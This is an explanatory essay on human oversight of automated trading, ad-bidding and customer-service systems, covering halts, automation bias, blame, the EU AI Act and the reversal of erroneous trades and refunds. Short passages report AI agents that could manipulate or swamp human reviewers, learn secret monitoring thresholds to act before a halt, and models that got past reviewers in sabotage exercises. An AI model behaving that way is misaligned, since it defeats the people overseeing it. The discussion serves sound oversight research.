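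The system would respond in tiers. It might first charge more for each transaction or limit how often certain agents can act. It could then slow down part of the market and, in the worst case, pause all non-essential activity. After any halt, reviewers would analyze the problem, and full operation would resume only once they had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. This is slower than CME's five-second pause, but it gives people time to examine the problem before the agents restart.

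Tomašev and colleagues also want people to check actions that affect the outside world, such as payments. They concede this may fail, because a capable system could manipulate the reviewers or send them more cases than they can handle. Some automated overseers may therefore need the power to stop agents faster than a person could.

If an agent has divided a task among 50 others, they may keep working after it has shut down. The system therefore has to track every delegated task and be able to stop those too. It also needs a safe way to resume them after a false alarm, since an agent stopped halfway through a task may have paid for something without recording it.

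The proposal is for future networks, and its most important details remain untested. Nobody knows which thresholds would separate a dangerous cascade from a busy day, or whether slowing one group of agents would move its work to another group, as orders moved between exchanges in 2010. Someone would also have to decide in advance which activity is too essential to pause.

Agents might also learn where the thresholds are and rush to act before a halt, which would be a new form of the magnet effect. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping the details of the monitoring secret from the agents. Exchanges publish their thresholds so that investors can plan around them, but the agents' owners couldn't do this if the thresholds were secret. The thresholds might not stay secret either, because agents that trip a limit often enough could work out roughly where it is.

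## When people could act but do not

When a fault develops slowly, people have time to stop the system but often don't. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI systems and found that nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 340 of those 972, somebody could have stopped it with an existing switch or legal power.

Two language models from rival companies coded the incidents. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five, so the counts are approximate. The incidents also come from a database of failures, which may leave out cases in which someone stopped a system before it did harm. The counts don't show why people didn't act. They may not have noticed or understood the fault, or they may have feared blame for stopping the system or lacked permission to do so.

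### Not noticing

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an influential paper about industrial control rooms, cites vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't pay proper attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm therefore has to alert them, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails, and people pay little attention to equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. A trader can likewise click through a confirmation box without taking in what it says.

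*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested how well people supervise software that is good but imperfect. Twenty-four adults used a flight simulator, tracking a target with a joystick and managing fuel by hand while software watched four gauges. The gauges showed sixteen faults every ten minutes. The software corrected most of them, and participants had ten seconds to press a key for each one it did not correct.

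For one group the software was equally reliable throughout, catching 14 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute period for some participants and nine for others. For another group it switched between these two levels from one period to the next. After the first 40 minutes, the group with changing software caught more than 80 percent of the faults that the software missed, while the detection rate of the group with constant software stayed low. Whether the constant software missed two faults per period or seven made no clear difference. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the group used to constant software improved but still did worse than the other.

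*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes a similar experiment with 40 people, in which the gap opened after about 20 minutes. But when participants had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they detected the software's failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. This is a good reason to give monitoring to someone with no other work at the time. At Citigroup, the desk that received the alerts in 2022 was covering for absent colleagues. However, participants in the 1992 experiment had at least two faults to find every ten minutes that the software had missed. A trading firm may go months without one, and a person who did nothing but watch would then run into the half-hour limit.

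People who rely on a machine to notice problems are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. People may fail to act because the system gave no alert, or they may follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, a campaign manager whose website counts every sale twice may never check the shop's order records because no alert has appeared. Or the manager may check them, see half as many sales as the platform reports, and trust the platform anyway. Green also cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

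When alarms often have harmless causes, people are slower to recognise a dangerous one. Perez recounts a 2014 case at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas, where staff attributed high-pressure alarms to a common, long-standing problem with liquid collecting in the vent pipes. The cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

Staff can therefore catch more faults with a less sensitive alarm. Suppose an agency's software checks 10,000 ad campaigns a day, of which ten have a fault. It flags all ten, along with 2 percent of the healthy campaigns, so staff receive about 210 alerts. If they have time for 70 and choose them at random, they will find about three of the faults. A less sensitive setting might flag only eight faulty campaigns and 20 healthy ones, and staff could then check all 28 and find all eight faults. Ranking the 210 alerts by the size of the possible loss might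 work as well without discarding any, if the ranking is good.

A company can also plant faults to test whether its supervisors are paying attention. A manager could add recordings of bad calls to the ones a supervisor reviews and count how many the supervisor catches. Bainbridge warns against making the machine itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it, but a planted recording harms no caller. It is less clear whether planted faults would improve attention. In the 1992 experiment, more frequent failures made no difference when their rate was constant, so varying the rate might work better.

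Recent work on AI agents shows the same gap between warning people and getting them to act. Perez cites a 2026 study in which a simple monitor flagged about 95 percent of agents' violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. Those figures cover only the warnings, which a person still has to act on. In sabotage exercises published in 2024, AI models got past human reviewers, and Perez attributes this as much to reviewers who had grown inattentive and trusting as to the models' skill.

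### Not understanding

Noticing a fault doesn't help much if the person can't work out what to do about it. Bainbridge argues that automation makes this more likely. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. But people learn to control a process through practice. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few well-timed moves, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep adjusting. After years of only monitoring, an experienced operator may have lost this skill and now has to control a process that is already behaving strangely.

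The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Someone who has to take over at once must act on much less information.

Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster. Nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules, so people can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why people should be the ones to decide.

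The argument partly applies to traders. Suppose a program quotes prices for 300 stocks and fails when its positions are only partly hedged. A trader who used to quote prices by hand will have forgotten some of what they knew about how many shares they could trade before the price moved, and a trader hired since the program arrived never learned it. Neither knows why the program held those positions.

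But a person needs no trading skill to see that the program's positions have passed a limit or to cancel its orders. Bainbridge herself recommends an automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. A trader needs the lost skill mainly afterwards, to close the positions. A firm can reduce that need with a prepared plan, such as selling stock index futures to offset most of the market risk while staff decide how to handle the rest.

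A campaign manager may have lost more skill than a control-room operator but usually has more time. Someone who has used auction-time bidding for years may not know what a click from a phone is worth on a Sunday evening, and would set poor bids by hand. But the manager can pause the campaign without knowing this, then spend a few hours reading the records or asking a colleague, which the operator can't do.

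Recognising a fault may be harder than responding to it. Bainbridge warns that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the failure is too large to control. Budget pacing can hide an error that makes every click look more valuable, because it lowers bids in response. In that case, the manager needs practice in reading the data more than in bidding.

Phone support has a related problem. If the machine handles all the simple calls, which earlier employees learned on, new employees have to start with the difficult ones.

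Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. An ad agency could easily run one small campaign with manual bids. In an experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, people alternated every ten minutes between doing a task by hand and leaving it to software. Their performance didn't suffer when they took the task back, but ten minutes is far too short for a skill to fade, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of years of monitoring.

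A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge therefore recommends training in general strategies, and one that matters in trading is deciding without knowing the cause. In a drill, a firm might show its staff positions that are growing for no apparent reason and see how long they take to disconnect the program. Staff who run the most reliable systems need the most training of this kind because they get so little practice from real faults, but their companies may see the least reason to pay for it.

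Explanations from the system may help, but they take time to read. Bainbridge says that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use a method and speed that they can follow, even if another method would work better. A bidding algorithm that sets millions of bids a second could explain only a small sample of them. Bainbridge also cites a 1980 study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer.

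### Not daring

Someone who notices a fault and understands it may still hesitate to stop the system, because everyone can see the lost sales or missed trades and will easily blame the person who ordered the stop if it was needless. Even a justified stop can be hard to defend, because the loss it prevented never happened and some colleagues may doubt that it would have.

Deciding whether to stop a system involves the same kind of cost comparison as deciding whether to hand over a call. Suppose a needless stop costs a trading firm $200,000 and a missed fault costs $5 million. The firm should stop the program if the chance of a real fault is above about 4 percent ($200,000 divided by $5.2 million). But if a needless stop would damage the career of the employee at the screen half as much as a missed fault would, the employee has reason to stop the program only if the chance is above 33 percent.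 At a 20 percent chance, this employee waits, which costs the firm $1 million on average, while stopping would have cost it $160,000 on average.

Missing a fault may not harm an employee's career much if many others missed it too. But the blame can also fall on one person, whose position the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having little control over it, which protects the system's makers and its reputation. Perez mentions a similar term, "liability sponge", which Elish coined with Tim Hwang.

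If Elish is right, fear of blame should make the nearest person quicker to stop the system, but it also gives that person a strong reason to pass the decision on. An employee who emails three managers and waits is safer from blame than one who acts alone, whatever happens next, but the fault continues in the meantime. Managers can change this by promising not to penalize anyone for a stop made on reasonable evidence, and by investigating late stops as thoroughly as needless ones. They can also set a rule in advance, such as disconnecting any program whose positions exceed a certain size, so that the employee only has to follow it.

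On public transport, it is hard to discourage needless stops without also discouraging necessary ones. London fines people who set off an emergency system on its railways without reasonable cause, and Perez reports that one British train operator recorded 219 malicious alarms in 2018. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranks. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

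People may not press a stop button even when it is marked. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and nobody pressed the button until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when a woman became trapped in the same escalator that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but so may the news of the death, and two incidents are too few to separate the effects.

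### Not being allowed

The person who first notices a fault often has authority over only a small part of the system. These arrangements are typical:

| System | Who may notice first | What they can usually stop | Who can stop the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading | Monitoring staff | One program, or nothing | The head of the desk, or risk staff |
| Ad bidding | An advertiser's campaign manager | That advertiser's campaigns | The platform |
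| Phone support | A caller, or the employee who takes over the call | That call | The manager or supplier who runs the phone agent |

Perez argues that a stop button is of little use unless the law or the organisation also settles who may press it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. Perez found that a stop had been possible in principle in 632 of the 972 incidents without one. In 506 of these, a means of stopping already existed, but the authority to use or require it was missing. In the other 126, somebody would first have had to develop the technology.

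This proportion depends heavily on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and similar material on online platforms as cases of missing authority, although software can't reliably screen out such material in advance. Authority was also the usual gap for economic harms, the category closest to trading and ad losses, at 128 cases to 11. For AI agents acting with little supervision, the usual gap was technical, at 30 cases to five.

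Other industries have given workers who see a danger a way to get it stopped. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to let the operator in charge of a unit order one. Neither has to wait for a senior manager. A phone company could likewise let any employee recommend suspending the automated phone agent's power to issue refunds, and let the shift supervisor suspend it.

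Guards and other railway staff carried small explosive charges that they could clip to the track to warn an approaching train. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, a driver whose train set one off had to stop and then proceed cautiously. The driver had to treat the absence of a further signal as a danger signal. A trading firm could apply the same principle by having its software suspend a program if nobody answers a serious alert within two minutes. This would sometimes interrupt good trades, but it would also stop a faulty program when nobody had read the emailed alert.

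### Can training, time and authority make oversight work?

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise that people must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts their assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. American judges, for example, often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so detained more people. Green also objects that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm, and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the employees who use it.

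Supporters of oversight can reply that most of these people were badly placed to do the job. Someone with proper training, enough time and real authority to disagree may do much better. Green's own survey of the evidence includes an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm that scores reports of child abuse and neglect. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the people who watched only the gauges also did well.

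This reply fits airline pilots less well, because they have both training and authority. If an aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before landing, they must abandon the approach and try again. According to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3 percent of such cases. They have little time, but they have practised the decision. Pilots probably continue because experience has taught them that most of these landings end safely. Traders who dismiss warnings and managers who ignore alerts get similar reassurance on most days. The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that are difficult to ignore.

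Training, time and authority are therefore probably necessary, but an organisation also needs to check whether its people use them. Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it show that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the evidence, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. A private company could run the same test without public review. For example, before it lets the machine issue refunds, it could measure how many planted errors its phone supervisors catch.

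### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for *high-risk* systems, a category that the Act defines mainly by listing uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 14, the maker of such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
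- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk.

Perez points out that these duties leave out much of what a person at the button needs to know, including who in the organisation may order a stop, how much evidence is enough, and what happens if the stop comes too late or turns out to be unnecessary. The Act also gives public authorities no power to use the button themselves, although they can order a dangerous system off the market. A company could install a working button and train its staff, who might still be afraid to press it.

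Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI that forms part of products under EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices.

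Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, will mostly not apply to the three systems, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include share trading, ordinary ad bidding or customer service. The list does include systems for targeting job advertisements, so software that decides who sees a vacancy may fall under Article 14 even if the same software would not when advertising shoes. It also includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as a person's voice. An automated phone agent that listens for anger in a caller's tone so that it can hand the call to a person sooner could therefore face stricter oversight rules than one that ignores tone.

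## Undoing the damage afterwards

When nobody stops a faulty system in time, people can still try to reverse what it did. They need a record of what happened, a rule for what counts as an error, and someone with the authority to apply that rule. Money or a corrected record must also be able to repair the loss. American stock exchanges have detailed rules for reversing trades, while advertisers mostly depend on the platform's decision. A customer who got a wrong answer from a machine may have to go to a tribunal.

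### The trades cancelled in May 2010

An exchange reverses a trade by cancelling it, so that the seller keeps the shares and the buyer keeps the money. American exchanges once had different rules for cancelling trades, and some relied heavily on their officials' judgement, according to Hedgeweek's *SEC approves new exchange rules breaking erroneous trades*. Common rules followed in 2009. According to the SEC (2009), an exchange could then consider cancelling a trade only if its price differed from the last sale by more than 10 percent for stocks under $25, 5 percent for those between $25 and $50, and 3 percent for those above $50. The review generally had to begin within 30 minutes of the trade and end within another 30.

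After the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the exchanges used a very different threshold. Schapiro (2010) told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that officials worked out a common standard as the markets closed. They would cancel any trade between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. priced 60 percent away from the last trade at or before 2:40. More than 20,000 trades met this test, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, but many others at very low prices stood.

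The Accenture trade at one cent was far beyond the limit. Procter & Gamble fell only about 37 percent, to a low of $39.37, so someone who sold 100 shares at that price had no remedy, despite receiving $3,937 for shares worth more than $6,000 earlier in the day. The SEC (2010) counted 326 securities with cancelled trades, of which 227 were exchange-traded funds and none was among the 30 companies in the Dow. Official investigators estimated that at least half of the cancelled share volume came from small investors' sell orders, according to a passage quoted by the trading firm Themis Trading.

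### Who loses when a trade is cancelled

Cancelling a trade also affects the trader on the other side. Suppose a share traded at $100 before the crash, and a trader bought 10,000 at $38 and sold them a minute later at $60, for a profit of $220,000. The purchase was 62 percent below the earlier price and the sale only 40 percent below, so under the 2010 standard the exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale. The trader now owes 10,000 shares. If the price has recovered to $98, buying them costs $380,000 more than the sale brought in.

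In Katten's *Bloomberg Speaks With Gary DeWaal on NYSE Glitch Implications*, DeWaal, a lawyer, described the same problem after a later failure. Traders often open or close other positions automatically in response to a trade, and those changes may no longer make sense once the exchange cancels the trade.

During the crash, nobody could know that the cut-off would be 60 percent, so a buyer at $38 took a risk unrelated to the company's value. The safest response was to stop buying. This is the main argument for a clear rule over a generous one. A low threshold and a long deadline protect more sellers, but they also leave more buyers unsure for longer whether they own the shares, when the market needs buyers. If the threshold is published in advance, traders can at least avoid prices that an exchange might cancel, or wait before hedging. PLANADVISER's *Trading Circuit Breakers Extended to ETFs*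 reports that the SEC itself said the 2010 process was "not transparent to market participants".

### The present rules

In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that gave officials less room to depart from fixed percentages. A similar version applies to trades made away from the exchanges, which FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, reviews. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* compares the price with the last sale before the disputed trade and sets these thresholds:

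| Last sale, or type of event | Regular hours, if the share has no price bands | Outside regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

If a share last sold for $40 and someone sells it at $36 before the market opens, the trade meets the 10 percent test. The threshold is higher in an event affecting 20 or more securities, because many trades may be in doubt and traders need to know quickly which ones will stand. This higher threshold is still half the figure used in 2010, and the sale of Procter & Gamble at $39.37 would probably have met it.

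An investor has to go through a broker to ask for a review of a trade. One exchange's rule text, filed with the SEC, gives the member firm 30 minutes from the trade to make the request. Another text filed with the SEC allows up to 60 minutes if the order came through a different market. Officials can also act without a request. FINRA officials should generally do so within 30 minutes of learning of the trade, or by the start of trading the next day in extraordinary circumstances. A firm that loses can usually appeal, unless FINRA made the decision jointly with an exchange.

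During regular hours, most shares now have the price bands described earlier, and since 2022 a trade inside the bands normally stands. NYSE argued for this change in the Federal Register (2022), saying that bands offer better protection because they prevent bad trades instead of reversing them, and that traders wanted to be certain which trades were final. But the rule leaves some mistakes without a remedy. If a share has bands of $95 and $105 and a trader sells 50,000 shares by mistake at $95.50, the trade stands and costs the firm $225,000 compared with selling at $100.

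Exchanges can still review trades if the bands were missing, if a technical fault let a trade through outside them, or in a few cases where they were set around a wrong price. NYSE gives the example of a company that replaces every ten of its shares with one. The old shares closed at $5, so the new ones should be worth about $50, but trading opens at $5 and the bands settle at $4.50 and $5.50. Every trade is then inside the bands, but at a price about 90 percent too low. The exchange can use $50 as the reference price and cancel the trades.

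### NYSE's missing auctions

The new rule had been in force only a few months when NYSE had to apply it to its own mistake. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) traces the mistake to the evening of January 23, 2023, when staff started the exchange's backup trading system for maintenance. Afterwards they sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off, and left the backup running. Partly because of this, an automatic check failed, but staff blamed unfinished maintenance and marked the check as passed.

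During the night, the backup sent empty quotes for 2,824 of the 3,421 securities listed on NYSE. Staff found it running and shut it down at 1:48 a.m., without realising that it had sent the quotes. Because of those quotes, the main system later operated as if the day's opening auctions had already taken place.

At 9:30 a.m., trading in the 2,824 securities therefore began without an auction. The system cancelled orders meant only for the auction and matched the rest. One company's shares swung by more than 27 percent within milliseconds. The first trades also set the price bands, and trading in 84 securities soon paused because their bands were set at the wrong levels. NYSE announced at 9:48 that everything was normal. Its staff discovered at 10:09 that auctions were missing, and at 10:53 they still didn't know how many.

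With a 30-minute deadline, a firm would have had to complain about a 9:30 trade by 10:00, nine minutes before the exchange understood what had happened. This is a good reason to let officials act without a request, as NYSE did. According to its statement, printed in Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023), NYSE cancelled trades in the affected securities made after 9:30 but before the bands arrived, if the price was further from the reference price than the bands would have allowed. For a large company's share with a reference price of $100, NYSE would cancel a trade at $94 but not one at $96. About 4,341 trades in 251 securities qualified for cancellation. NYSE processed most of the cancellations that day and planned to finish the rest the next day.

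It also relabelled about 1,369 trades in the 84 paused securities, so that their prices no longer counted towards the day's high or low. This corrected the public price record but didn't return anyone's shares.

Cancelling trades doesn't help an investor whose auction order never executed. A separate NYSE rule lets firms claim for losses from a system failure, including losses on orders that should have executed and didn't, according to BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE Gets Wave of Sell Orders Unleashing Stock Market Chaos*. NYSE paid member firms more than $5.77 million in claims over the failure. In March 2026 it also agreed to a $9 million penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Staff now need a second person's approval before marking a failed check as passed, and NYSE monitors whether each auction has run.

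### Refunds for advertising

An ad platform also judges the consequences of its own faults, but it has no published test like the exchange's. The platform holds the records of how its algorithm bid. An advertiser can show that spending doubled, but not what the algorithm would have bid if it had worked properly. After its failure in April 2023, Meta first required each advertiser to submit a claim and rejected many of the claims, according to AdExchanger.

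The same opinion column criticises Google and Meta for repaying advertisers in ad credits instead of cash, which it says their terms allow. The clothes seller who lost $12,500 had to take out a loan to cover the gap. If she normally spends $100 a day on ads, she would need 125 days to use a credit for the full amount, and she couldn't use it to repay her loan. A large advertiser that spends $12,500 every morning would hardly notice the difference. The usual defence of credits, that the advertiser would have spent the money on the platform anyway, is therefore much weaker for small businesses.

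According to Swipe Insight, the online shop whose spending jumped 76 percent in a day recovered £178,230 from Google after four months and more than 30 emails. Google eventually acknowledged a fault in its bidding system that had affected certain Shopping campaigns since January 20. It called the payment a goodwill gesture, which suggests it didn't accept a duty to pay. This account is a second-hand summary of the advertiser's claims. If it is accurate, the shop succeeded partly because it could turn to Google's sales team for large customers. A small shop with the same evidence might have had nobody to ask.

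Refunding advertisers does less harm than cancelling trades on an exchange, because the ad platform received at least part of the money itself and can return it without taking a purchase away from an innocent buyer. But the platform can't repay every advertiser who has a bad day, since many bad days come from the advertiser's own settings or from chance. A reasonable rule might be to repay automatically whenever the platform has confirmed a fault, in cash if the advertiser prefers, and to let someone outside the company decide disputed cases.

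### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A customer who acts on a machine's wrong answer may have to prove both what the answer was and how much it cost them. Jake Moffatt did this against Air Canada in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. His case concerned a text chatbot on the airline's website, not a telephone agent.

Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. The same day, the chatbot told Moffatt that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced fare on November 17. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay. Moffatt says they did not accept its offer of a $200 coupon.

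In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal member, Rivers (2024), replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a company is responsible for all the information on its site. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all of this, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

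The tribunal awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Adding up the fares, charges and taxes listed in the decision gives damages of $670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt $20.

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, while a caller to telephone support usually has no recording and depends on the company's. But Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare, about $380 each way, came from a phone call with an employee, and Rivers accepted it because the airline could have provided the real fare and didn't. A caller without a recording may therefore still win if the company offers no evidence of its own.

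The decision has limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis but expected many similar cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) treats it as a small step from earlier law, which already dealt with liability for pre-programmed automated tools.

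Individual claims are also a poor way to correct a fault that affects many people. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 customers the same wrong answer, each loses $650, and one goes to a tribunal. The company pays about $800 for a fault that cost its customers $650,000. Air Canada said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. To help earlier customers too, a company would have to search its transcripts for the wrong answer and contact everyone who received it.

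### What reversal costs, and what it can't reach

The three systems differ most in how long a reversal takes and who decides on it:

| | Stock trade | Ad spending | Wrong answer to a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Usually the same day or the next | Two to three weeks before repayments began (Google 2021, Meta 2023), four months in the reported £178,230 case | Nearly 15 months from application to award (Moffatt) |
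| Effort for the person harmed | A prompt request through a broker, or none if officials act | None if the platform admits a fault, otherwise possibly months of emails | Emails, then a tribunal claim |
| Who decides | Exchange officials, using a published price test | The platform | The company, then a tribunal |
| Who pays | The other side of the trade, or sometimes the exchange | The platform | The company |

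Exchanges can decide quickly because their test needs little more than two prices and a time. A tribunal has to decide whether a company took care and whether a customer acted reasonably, which takes longer but can deal with harm that no formula was written to cover.

These procedures can't reverse every loss. An investor who sees a false price and sells a different share in response has made a valid trade at a normal price, so an exchange has no reason to cancel it. If trades over several days were based on the same seriously wrong information about a security, FINRA can treat them as one event, but not once they have settled. An advertiser can recover the cost of wasted clicks but not the customers it would have reached that day.

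In customer service, a wrong answer may cause harm that isn't financial. If the chatbot had wrongly told Moffatt that Air Canada had no bereavement fares, and Moffatt had stayed at home because of the price, money could not have made up for missing the funeral. The airline would also have had no ticket, claim or complaint from which to learn that its chatbot was wrong.
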